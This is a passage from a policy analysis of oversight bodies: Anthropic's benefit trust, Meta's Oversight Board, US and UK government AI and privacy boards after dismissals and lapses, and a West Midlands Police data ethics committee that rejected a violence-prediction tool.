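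The flotation changed who could use such a power. If the shareholders vote in the ordinary way, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so nobody can reach a supermajority without them. If the threshold were 85%, for example, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

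Morley and colleagues described the failsafe as protection for shareholders against the trustees. On the figures above, outside shareholders could no longer use it alone, so the trust is safer from investors who want faster profits but less safe from the founders. As long as the founders value the trust, hardly anyone can interfere with it, but if they turned against it, they would already have more than half of the general vote.

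As a further safeguard, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose if someone who does not share its mission acquired the Class T stock. But the new holder would choose most of the directors who decide what those provisions require.

### Is the trust too weak?

Critics have doubted the trust's strength since 2023. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that described Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The trustees may therefore hesitate to do anything investors would strongly oppose.

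In its original announcement, Anthropic replied that people rarely get such a structure right at the first attempt. If the trustees were foolish or the rules unworkable, an unchangeable trust could do lasting damage. The company also said it was not yet ready to offer the trust as an example for others. Morley and colleagues, who were Anthropic's lawyers and had good reason to praise their work, likewise called it "a kind of modest experiment".

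This answer was good in 2023, when the trust was new and could elect one director. It is less satisfying for a company with an expected value of $1.5 trillion. But the criticism is also somewhat weaker now, because the rising threshold and the founders' votes have made it harder for investors to end the experiment.

Another criticism is that the trust has never visibly opposed the company. Its known achievements are appointments, starting with Kreps and Hastings. Rosenbacke and colleagues would consider its power to change the company's course only a claim until somebody tests it. Anthropic could answer that it designed the trust for extreme events and expected public benefit and commercial success to coincide most of the time. The trustees may also have influenced decisions privately, since managers have good reason to listen to people who can replace the board. Years without public conflict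 are about equally likely whether the trust is effective and discreet or merely passive.

The trust's closeness to management is partly deliberate. Morley and colleagues wanted the trustees to have both independence and "a close working relationship" with the company, so the trustees must consult the chief executive about their successors. People who never spoke to management would probably choose directors badly. But the lawyers gave the right to enforce the trust agreement to the company and to groups of large, long-standing shareholders, and mention no similar right for the public. If the trustees neglected the public in favour of profit, the company and these shareholders would be best placed to sue them, even though they would have benefited from the neglect.

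### Secrecy

Some of these arguments continue because outsiders have had to work from summaries. In October 2026, loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a "Voting Agreement" to which the trust appeared to be a party. The request was reasonable, since Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity and the trust exists to hold it to that purpose.

Anthropic's share filing later that month disclosed details including the powers of each class of stock and the founders' majority. The company declined to comment when Reuters asked about the arrangements.

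The Voting Agreement could matter more than any threshold for amendments because, as loops pointed out, it might require the trust to elect directors in a particular way. The trustees can choose who fills the four seats if the agreement only records procedures, but however independent they are, they control fewer than four if it requires them to accept someone else's candidates.

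## Meta's Oversight Board: protected seats and a scope the company sets

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about whether to remove posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the plan in 2018, and the board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its members have more job security than anyone on the bodies described so far. Meta cannot dismiss them or take back money it has already put into the trust that pays them. Fifteen of the 20 founding members were still serving in December 2026, but the board's work had changed considerably by then.

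### Correcting automated moderation

Software makes many of Meta's moderation decisions. A classifier estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. Depending on the estimate, Meta leaves the post alone, sends it to a human reviewer or removes it immediately.

The board has dealt with this software's mistakes from the start. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's review of its first five years, describes its 2021 finding that Meta's systems were removing breast cancer awareness posts because they misread images with text on them. It also reports that Meta built a new classifier, which sent an extra 1,000 such posts to human reviewers in one 28-day period in 2023. In a 2022 case, a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, which let the software remove every copy posted.

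The board also pressed Meta to label AI-generated material. Over 29 days in October 2024, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked for more information on under 2% of the Facebook items and about 4% of the Instagram ones, so it is unclear how much the labels helped. The board first ruled on an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement in the second half of 2025, according to Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Two pieces on deepfakes followed in September 2026.

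### How members get and keep their seats

Facebook picked four co-chairs, who then spent much of 2020 working with the company to choose the other 16 founding members. According to Wired, Facebook and these 20 people were to choose another 20, after which the company would have no part in appointments. The board never reached 40 members, and it was little more than half that size when Meta gave up its role in appointments in April 2023.

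Under the Oversight Board's current bylaws, dated June 2025, a committee of members interviews candidates, and each candidate needs a majority vote of the board. The trustees then have 30 days to appoint or reject them. The board is therefore self-perpetuating, like Anthropic's trust, except that outsiders can refuse its choices.

Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. Renewal is automatic for anyone who wants to stay and has met their contractual duties, so members do not have to please anybody to get another term.

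Removing a member normally requires a two-thirds vote of the other members (13 of 19 at the board's present size) and the trustees' approval. Members can be removed only for breaching the code of conduct. The original charter, which Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) reproduces, barred trustees from removing members over their content decisions, and the bylaws repeat the ban.

Another clause weakens this protection by letting the trustees remove a member without a board vote if they find a breach of the code. The code is broad enough to disqualify a member over any matter that "creates a reputational risk to the board", which could describe an unpopular opinion. There is no public sign that the trustees have used the clause in this way.

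The co-chairs' leadership posts are less secure than their seats on the board. The trustees and co-chairs together manage the company that employs the board's staff, and as its managers they can remove a co-chair from the post without alleging misconduct. A co-chair removed this way remains an ordinary member of the board.

#### The trust

Meta pays into a trust, which funds the board through a separate company. Meta also selects the trustees, who appoint board members and safeguard the money but may not interfere in cases. In November 2025 there were six individual trustees, the most the bylaws allow, chaired by the lawyer Stephen Neal, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*.

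Critics noticed early that this left Meta some indirect influence. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* pointed out that the board's independence depended on its budget, appointments and removals, and that the company and the trustees kept authority over them. Meta has since left appointments to the board and the trustees, but it still decides how much new money to provide.

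### What Meta must obey

The board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law. Meta has seven days to restore or remove the post. It must also apply the ruling to identical posts in a similar context, if it decides it has the technical means. The board's recommendations about Meta's policies are only advice, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

By the Oversight Board's count in December 2025, Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. In September 2026, the board's home page listed 60% of more than 250 recommendations as "implemented or in progress". The home page is presumably out of date, but the figures are still hard to reconcile. Going from 60% of 250 to 75% of 300 would mean that Meta implemented 75 more recommendations while the board made only 50 new ones. Meta may have acted late on some old recommendations, or the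 board may have changed how it counts.

A panel of five members decides a standard case. The staff assign them at random as far as possible, with at least one from the region concerned. A majority of the whole board can send the panel's draft decision to a new panel. The board keeps the panellists' names secret for their safety, so outsiders cannot use the random assignment to study how individual members affect rulings. They can read a dissent but don't know who wrote it, and they cannot tell whether replacing a member has changed any votes.

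Meta has more control over the board's scope than over its members. WhatsApp and private messages are outside that scope unless Meta decides to include them. Two-thirds of the members must agree before Meta can amend its own commitments in a way that takes a power from the board. Members can therefore block some cuts to the board's scope, but they cannot make Meta extend it.

This veto does not cover the list of decisions that users can appeal. That list is in a different part of the bylaws, which Meta can amend after merely consulting the board. The trustees must consent, but they may not withhold consent unreasonably.

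### Five founders gone in six years

The Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* lists 20 members as of December 2026. Five of the founding members listed by Rappler are no longer on the roster: Evelyn Aswad, Catalina Botero-Marino, Jamal Greene, Pamela Karlan and Maina Kiai. The roster does not include reasons for the departures, but Karlan left in 2021 to join the US Justice Department. Aswad was still a co-chair in December 2025, when the board had 21 members.

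The five members who joined later are Suzanne Nossel, Paolo Carozza, Khaled Mansour, Pamela San Martín and Kenji Yoshino. The regional balance has hardly changed. Five members are from the United States, as in 2020, and a Mexican has in effect replaced a Colombian. Across the bylaws' seven regions, the only net change is that sub-Saharan Africa has lost a seat and the Middle East and North Africa has gained one.

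The professional mix has shifted slightly away from law schools. Four of the five founding members who left worked at one, compared with two of the five newcomers. The other three newcomers are a former head of the writers' organisation PEN America, a former UN spokesman and a former Mexican election official. No member is a computer scientist by profession, although Nicolas Suzor, a founding member, studies the regulation of automated systems.

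Yoshino, the newest member, joined in February 2023, two months before Meta gave up its say in appointments. The board has therefore had sole responsibility for appointments for more than three years, but every current member joined while Meta still took part. Harris (2022), writing for Meta in *Introducing New Members of the Oversight Board*, said the company and the board had selected that year's three new members together.

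This does not make the members loyal to Meta. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) credits the board with meaningful independence and real reforms to Meta's moderation, but doubts the larger claims for its legitimacy.

### January 2025

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in January 2025 that the company would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely instead on Community Notes, in which users add context to each other's posts. Meta also weakened hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ people, and stopped removing many kinds of rule-breaking posts unless a user reported them, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*.

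Meta made these changes without submitting them to the board for review. It had always set its own general policies, so it did not have to remove a member or amend the bylaws. Because the board judges posts partly by those policies, the changes also altered some of the rules it applies.

One of the board's prospective powers lost much of its value through what Hacker and colleagues would call drift. Under the bylaws, users would eventually be able to appeal to the board when fact-checkers rated their posts false. That provision was still in the bylaws in June 2025, although Meta had by then ended its fact-checking programme in the United States.

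In its April 2025 verdict, the board said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily", departing from its regular procedure, and had not said publicly whether it had first examined their effects on human rights, TheWrap reported. Carozza had already told Engadget that the board was working on the rewritten hate speech policy.

Meta did consult the board about expanding Community Notes worldwide, and the board agreed in the second half of 2025 to advise on it. When Meta announced a test in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, the co-chairs said in a public statement that they saw advantages for free expression but warned of the risks of abandoning independent fact-checks, according to FinanzNachrichten.de (2026).

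#### Did publicity make a difference?

The January changes are good evidence that a company can bypass an oversight body even when its members' seats are fully secure. The membership rules protect the board from a company that wants more sympathetic members, but they do little if the company stops referring important questions to it.

The board's defenders can reply that bypassing it has consequences for Meta, because the board publishes its reasons and Meta has to answer. This has often worked. After the board argued that an Iranian protest slogan meant "down with Khamenei" and was not a threat, Meta allowed it during the protests, and Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same accounts. The board also made 32 recommendations on cross-check, a programme that gives prominent users' posts extra review before Meta removes them. Rule-breaking posts had stayed up for weeks or months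 during this review. In the first half of 2023 Meta reported that it was resolving 90% of these reviews 96% faster than in the previous six months.

The board returned to cross-check in October 2026, after Meta had wrongly acted against the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and against advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his country's election campaign. The board asked why cross-check had not covered the accounts, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026). It could ask such a specific question partly because its earlier inquiry had made the details of the programme public.

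Publicity seems to have worked best on narrow matters, where Meta could fix a problem without changing its strategy. Meta accepted the criticism of its January policy but continued with Community Notes. After five years, Newton wrote in *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that few people were satisfied with the result.

### Less money and more work on AI

Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 to fund six years of work and added $150 million three years later, according to Sun Journal. These grants are irrevocable, so Meta cannot punish a ruling by taking the money back. It can still provide less next time, because the bylaws let it decide future funding after reading the trust's reports on how well the board is working.

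In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing anonymous sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying altogether after that. It also reported that staff expected another round of layoffs and that Meta had been referring fewer cases and policy questions. The following month, Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would secure operations through 2028 and that Meta would keep referring difficult cases. He gave no amount, so the announcement is compatible with Platformer's report, and the board may survive until then on a smaller budget.

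The board's remit was meanwhile growing. A pilot in 2026 allowed it to review Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts. In July it published its first research outside social media, which examined whether AI models restrict political speech. One of Meta's Llama models was among those tested, but Meta had no part in the work, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. The Oversight Board (2026) credited Suzor with helping to lead the research. The board therefore moved into AI without recruiting anyone, drawing partly on a founding member's existing expertise.

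In October the board addressed AI developers directly in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). It had long wanted to work for other companies, but as of April Meta had declined to allow this, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. Platformer reported that the two sides were also discussing separating completely, after which the trust would create a new body to serve other technology companies.

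The board will soon have to replace most of its members in any case. The 15 remaining founding members joined in 2020, so they should all reach the nine-year limit around May 2029. The bylaws stagger the co-chairs' second terms but have no such rule for ordinary members. Unless the board starts recruiting earlier, the other five members will have to fill 15 seats a few months after the committed funding runs out.

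## Government boards ended by dismissal or by lapse

Governments can often dismiss the members of their boards, whereas Meta could not dismiss its Oversight Board's members and had to bypass the board instead. In the first two days of Donald Trump's second term, in January 2025, his administration ended all memberships of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees and began removing three of the four members of a privacy watchdog. Britain closed two AI advisory boards in 2023 with much less controversy.

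### Two boards at Homeland Security

The department announced its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024, following an executive order on AI that President Biden signed the previous autumn. The board was to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and airports. Of its 22 founding members, 13 ran large companies. Some of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, sold AI or the chips it runs on, while others, such as Delta Air Lines, were more likely to buy it. The remaining seats went mostly to civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials.

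Critics objected that companies would be advising the government on limits to their own products, and that open-source developers had no seat. The department could answer that it needed people who knew how the models and the infrastructure worked. The chief executives outnumbered the other members 13 to 9, but the board only gave advice. Its main product, a voluntary framework from November 2024, divided responsibility for safe AI among developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators.

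On 20 January 2025 the department's acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all current memberships of its advisory committees, including the AI board. In his memo, he gave two reasons: preventing the misuse of resources and concentrating on national security. The department said former members could reapply. On the same day, Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had been the board's original justification.

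The memo also removed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyberattacks much as accident investigators study plane crashes. In 2024 the board had blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a break-in by Chinese hackers. When its members were removed, it was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. There is no public sign that anyone completed the inquiry.

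Some of the Cyber Safety Review Board's members worked for technology companies, and witnesses at a Senate hearing in 2024 had warned of conflicts of interest. That was a reasonable argument for replacing some members or tightening the recusal rules, but a weaker one for stopping an investigation midway. Huffman did not make that argument in the memo, and he treated every committee alike, regardless of its members' ties or the progress of its work.

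### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether American surveillance programmes respect people's rights. Congress created it after the 9/11 Commission recommended such a body. One party may hold no more than three of its five seats, and members serve six-year terms. The board relies on its access to secret programmes and on its published reports, because it cannot order an intelligence agency to stop anything. Its 2014 report on the National Security Agency's mass collection of phone records helped persuade Congress to replace that programme, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

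The board's work included AI because agencies use it to identify people. The board spent years investigating the face recognition that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been testing at airport checkpoints since 2017.

On 21 January 2025 a White House personnel official emailed two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They refused and were fired, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Trump also dismissed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, whose term was due to end within days, MeriTalk reported. One seat was already empty, so the board was left with only Beth Williams, a Republican appointee, and lacked the three members it needs for a quorum.

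#### What one member could still do

The agency kept operating after it lost its quorum. Williams said in a speech that its lawyers, analysts and technologists were still working on projects the board had opened before then. Under a new policy for periods without a quorum, staff could publish reports and recommendations on those projects with her approval. She could also direct work in her own capacity as a member, request documents from government departments and arrange interviews.

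An interview after the dismissals, published in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, gave the airport report as an example of work the board could not release without a quorum. Williams later released it as a staff report in place of a board vote, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. The report described the TSA's use of face recognition in detail and called for public disclosure and debate. The public therefore got the findings of a long investigation into AI, but without the votes and dissents of a full board. Biometric Update could not establish whether the heads of the TSA or its parent department accepted the findings.

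A second report, in September 2023, caused more trouble. It covered Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and officials can search the results for a particular American. The board found that the programme posed "significant privacy and civil liberties risks" (quoted by Reason), particularly from those searches.

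The staff published a new report in April 2026, the month Congress had to renew Section 702 or let it expire. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) found the report largely favourable to Section 702. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) welcomed it as a strong case for renewal and noted that it defended the value of searches for information about Americans. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called it "a solo publication by Williams" and said it was not a board report in any meaningful sense.

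The dismissals may not explain the whole change of tone, because the programme had changed as well. Williams and the board's other Republican had dissented from the 2023 report, so removing the Democrats left a member of the old minority in charge of what the board published. But the 2026 report by the PCLOB staff also has sections on new training at the FBI, new penalties for improper searches and a larger role for outside lawyers before the surveillance court. It also says that the FBI's systems need further improvement. These changes might have made a full board more favourable in 2026 than in 2023, but its members would probably have disagreed in public, and members of Congress could have read both sides before they voted.

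#### The same board in 2017

The board had shrunk to one member before without anyone being dismissed, because members left one after another and nobody replaced them. When Rachel Brand's term ended in early 2017, Elisabeth Collins was the only member left. She too had dissented from a critical report, rejecting its 2014 finding that the phone records programme was illegal.

Even without the dismissals of 2025, the board could soon have lapsed again as members' terms ended. Felten's term was due to end on 29 January 2025, after which he could stay for at most another year while the government found a successor. Franklin's term was ending too. If Trump had dismissed nobody and appointed nobody, only LeBlanc and Williams could have remained by the end of January 2026, one short of a quorum. The dismissals brought the loss of a quorum forward by a year at most. They also removed LeBlanc, whose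 term ran until 2028.

### The dismissed members in court

LeBlanc and Felten sued. On 21 May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the president could remove members of the privacy board only for cause. He wrote that an unlimited power to dismiss them would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) confirmed LeBlanc as a member and allowed Felten to serve until 29 January 2026, unless the Senate confirmed a successor sooner.

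On 1 July three D.C. Circuit judges suspended Walton's order while the government appealed (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). That October the court postponed the hearing until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

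The privacy board's members had an extra difficulty, because the law creating the board does not list grounds for removal. The Justice Department argued that Congress was unlikely to have restricted removal without saying so when it rewrote the law in 2007, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). LeBlanc and Felten replied that the 2007 law had added fixed, staggered terms and deleted a line that let members serve at the president's "pleasure", according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). A supporting brief, quoted by Ron Wyden's Senate office (2025), warned that a president with unrestricted removal power could dismiss members until the board lost its quorum, which Trump had already done.

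### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection and competition law, and its five commissioners serve seven-year terms. Congress had allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

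Slaughter relied on a 1935 case, *Humphrey's Executor*, in which the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that President Roosevelt could not dismiss a trade commissioner over a disagreement about policy. The Court reasoned that the commission's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the executive's. Lawmakers relied on the decision for decades when they gave members of other agencies similar protection.

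On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power on the president's behalf must be removable at will. In the Court's view, the commission uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them. Roberts also argued that when officials use power badly, voters should know whom to blame and be able to vote that person out, which is harder if the president can blame commissioners he was not allowed to dismiss.

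Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). She found the historical evidence more mixed than the majority did and predicted chaos in the lower courts because the majority had not said how far its reasoning went.

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld protection for its governors because of the Fed's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as narrow and says the Court faulted the administration for not letting the dismissed governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case.

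The next day, the Supreme Court declined to take the case of a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. In its following term it also declined the case of Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump had removed from the National Labor Relations Board, as Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter* reported. These refusals set no precedent, but they left in place lower court rulings that allowed both dismissals.

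#### What remains open for the privacy board

*Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress can protect officials who have no executive power from dismissal. Roberts noted that earlier cases had distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. The privacy board investigates and reports, so it has a better claim to protection than the trade commission did. But its statute places it within the executive branch, and LeBlanc and Felten must still show that Congress meant to protect them.

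The appeal was apparently undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (Hannah James, 2026) urged the court to side with the members. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that an appeals panel had considered dismissals at two little-known boards, probably including this one.

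A ruling for both men would not restore the board's quorum. It could return only LeBlanc to his seat, because Felten's extra year ended in January 2026. LeBlanc and Williams would be one member short, and the president would still decide whether to nominate anyone else.

### What this means for a new AI regulator

If Congress created a five-member AI commission that could write safety rules, fine developers and order a company to hold back a model, its members would use the kinds of power at issue in *Slaughter*. A clause protecting them from dismissal would almost certainly fail, and an AI regulator has no history like the Federal Reserve's to support an exception.

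The commission would probably survive, because when the Court finds a removal clause unconstitutional, it usually strikes out only that clause. Members of Congress who voted for a powerful regulator expecting it to be independent would then have given its powers to the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Gorsuch observed that taking such powers back may require enough votes to override a veto. This is a severe form of the problem that Horn and Shepsle identified, because control of the agency passes to later presidents too.

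Congress can still require a quorum, Senate consent to appointments, or a supermajority for important decisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that if the president's party holds a bare majority of seats, a supermajority rule means its members must win over someone from the other side. It also warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act.

The effect of dismissals would depend heavily on whether the law requires a fixed number of votes or a share of the commissioners in office. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model requires four votes from a five-member AI commission, and the president dismisses the two commissioners who don't belong to the president's party. The remaining three cannot approve the release, even unanimously. If the law instead required four-fifths of the commissioners in office, the same three could approve it with a unanimous vote.

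A fixed requirement of four votes would limit a president who wanted weak oversight. But it could help a president who wanted to punish a company, because dismissing two commissioners would block all of the company's new models. Congress would have to decide which of these abuses was the greater risk.

The work could also be divided between two bodies. A presidential agency could enforce the rules, while a separate panel, whose members were protected from dismissal, investigated accidents and published its findings. That protection might survive *Slaughter*, depending partly on how the courts treat the privacy board, but only because the panel could not compel anyone to do anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control strictly, as requiring the ability to interrupt an action in time, and by that definition the panel would not control AI.

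### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress provided for the National AI Advisory Committee in a law on AI research that took effect in January 2021. The Commerce Department appointed the first members in 2022 to advise the president on subjects including research, jobs and competitiveness. Because the committee exists by statute, a president cannot abolish it by revoking an executive order.

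That protects the committee's legal existence but does little to protect its membership. The first members had three-year terms, which would have run out in 2025 unless the department renewed them. It is unclear who, if anyone, now holds the seats, or whether the committee still does any work.

### Britain's two quiet endings

Britain set up its AI Council in 2019 to advise ministers and encourage the use of AI. Its members came from industry, universities and public bodies. In January 2021 the council published a roadmap calling for a national AI strategy, and the government produced one that September. The government ended the council in 2023 as it turned to a wider group of advisers and a new £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce.

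The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was a government unit with a board of outside experts. The board first met in 2018 and at one time seemed likely to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms. Recorded Future News reported in September 2023 that the government had closed the board without a public announcement, and that officials had updated its web page in a way that sent no alert to subscribers. Former members, speaking anonymously, said official interest had varied under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state.

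A government spokesperson replied that the appointments had been for fixed terms and that the unit was now drawing on a broader range of experts, including former members, without a formal board. It is unclear how much warning members of either body received. The unit's staff continued their work, and in 2024 the unit became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in 2025. It employs researchers who test advanced models, which neither of the old boards could have done with a few part-time members. This was probably an improvement for anyone worried about dangerous models. The institute did not replace the ethics board's scrutiny of more ordinary systems, such as software that helps a council decide whom to investigate for fraud. The ethics unit's staff could still study such systems, but they worked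 for the government whose software they were studying.

### Comparing dismissal with lapse

The American dismissals produced emails with deadlines, a lawsuit and a 71-page judgment. Congress and the public could see who had removed the members and argue about whether he had the right to. They could do the same when the American health secretary replaced an entire vaccine panel in 2025. By contrast, a member whose term has ended has little to challenge in court, and officials can say, often truthfully, that they have not dismissed anyone.

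Dismissal also stops unfinished work at once, as it did with the Salt Typhoon inquiry. A lapse gives a board time to finish its reports if members know it is coming, but it can go on for years without anyone having to defend it. In 2017 the privacy board still had the same legal powers but almost no members to use them.

Both governments could reasonably argue that ministers and presidents answer to voters, and that a new government should not have to take advice from people its predecessor chose. This argument is strongest for bodies like the Homeland Security AI board, which existed to advise the department's own leaders. It is weaker for the privacy board, which also exists to tell Congress and the public what the president's agencies are doing, because voters can hardly hold a president accountable for surveillance they don't know about.

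Cost is a weaker explanation, since part-time advisers are cheap compared with a £100 million taskforce or the damage from a telephone network break-in. Duplication was a better reason in Britain, where several groups were advising the same ministers about AI. The government could have said so openly when it closed the ethics board, and named the experts who would replace it. Without a list of the new advisers, outsiders cannot check whether the government still consults anyone inclined to disagree with it.

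## The data ethics committee of West Midlands Police, from 2019

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and nearby towns, has had a committee reviewing its data and AI tools since 2019. The committee can only advise, like the national boards that Britain let lapse in 2023. But it publishes its members' questions and advice, so outsiders can follow a project from proposal to outcome.

### Who appoints the members and what they review

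The committee advises the chief constable, who runs the force, and the elected police and crime commissioner (PCC), who oversees it. Its rules are in West Midlands PCC's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019). The commissioner chooses the chair and, with the chief constable's agreement, the outside members. The force and the commissioner's office each have a seat, but neither representative may chair the committee.

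The two officials can remove a member if both agree, "acting reasonably", that this is in the public interest, and they must give the member written reasons. This standard is looser than removal for cause because they need not allege misconduct. Members are unpaid and serve three-year terms, normally no more than two.

The rules call for two data scientists, a human rights expert, a senior civil servant and four residents of the region, as well as people from campaigning and crime prevention groups. The commissioner's office advertised for members at local universities and through an agency specialising in ethnic minority recruitment, according to West Midlands PCC. The quorum is five and must include a data scientist, a human rights expert, a resident and the chair. This prevents members of a single profession from approving an algorithm on their own, but it also makes a quorum harder to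 reach. A meeting in June 2021 fell short of the quorum, and members had to ratify its advice the following month.

Most proposals come from the Data Analytics Lab, the force's team of data scientists. Once senior officers have approved a project, the lab presents it to the committee, answers questions and leaves the room. The committee can then advise approving the project, approving it with minor or major amendments, or rejecting it. It can also ask for more information or, once a tool is in use, advise whether to change course. The chief constable and commissioner may ignore the advice but should normally explain why. They also decide whether any papers are too sensitive to publish.

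### A tool to predict serious violence

The Most Serious Violence project best shows the committee at work. It belonged to the National Data Analytics Solution, a Home Office programme that West Midlands Police led for several forces. The tool would score people known to the police on their risk of committing a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. It used crime and intelligence reports, custody records and data on organised crime. In November 2019, the programme's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) described the tool as nearly ready for use.

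Superintendent Nick Dale presented the tool to the committee that month. He expected that if it picked out the 100 people at highest risk in the West Midlands, 54 of them would commit such an offence. West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2019) records that members asked what officers would learn from the list, how the tool handled uncertain intelligence, and what harm might come to people it wrongly flagged. Almost all of them thought 54 in 100 was very low.

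Dale said the data covered about 2.4 million people, of whom roughly 1,300 would commit a first offence of this kind. A random list of 100 people would usually contain none of them, so the tool was supposedly about 1,000 times better than chance. Members asked for an independent review by experts, including a data scientist, but nobody seems to have asked whether the claimed accuracy was implausibly high. The committee voted unanimously to request more information.

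The figure was wrong. In March 2020 the project team reported that, while preparing the tool for use, it had found a coding error in how it defined the training data, the past cases from which the model learned (National Data Analytics Solution, 2020). With the data available, the team could not predict first offences with a gun or knife "with any degree of precision".

West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020) lists members' written comments alongside the team's replies. One member called the error a "stark reminder" that a faulty model could lead police to act against people they had no reasonable basis to suspect. Another asked why the team was already looking for something else to predict before it had worked out why the first attempt failed. The committee again asked for more information, and advised the team to consider whether police data could be used to predict violence at all.

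The team returned in July with an easier task for the model, which no longer had to predict a first offence or one involving a gun or knife. Officers would use the scores to narrow lists they had drawn up by other means. National Data Analytics Solution (2020) describes a test on past data in which the force's existing method selected 65 people, 24 of whom committed serious violence within two years. The model flagged 29 of the 65, and 13 of those 29 committed serious violence.

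The success rate therefore rose from 37% to 45%, but choosing 29 of the 65 at random would have found about 11 offenders on average, only two fewer than the model did. Officers who focused on the flagged group would also have missed the other 11 offenders on their own list. The team called the results preliminary and said the tool was not ready for use.

West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2020) records that one member felt the project was "being pushed forward no matter what", and that several others agreed. The committee unanimously advised rejection. It had already asked how the tool would improve on existing decisions and what would protect young people from harmful interventions, but it still lacked a clear account of either. The police stopped developing the tool and never used it, according to Futurism, which was summarising a report in Wired.

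The committee did not find the error, and the redesigned tool was weak enough that the police might have dropped it anyway. But the committee had declined to endorse the original tool before anyone knew it was faulty, when the force thought it was nearly ready.

At its July meeting, the committee gave unanimous advice on seven projects. It supported three with amendments, asked for more information on three and opposed only the violence tool. It also praised the lab for abandoning a model meant to predict violence from reports of community tension.

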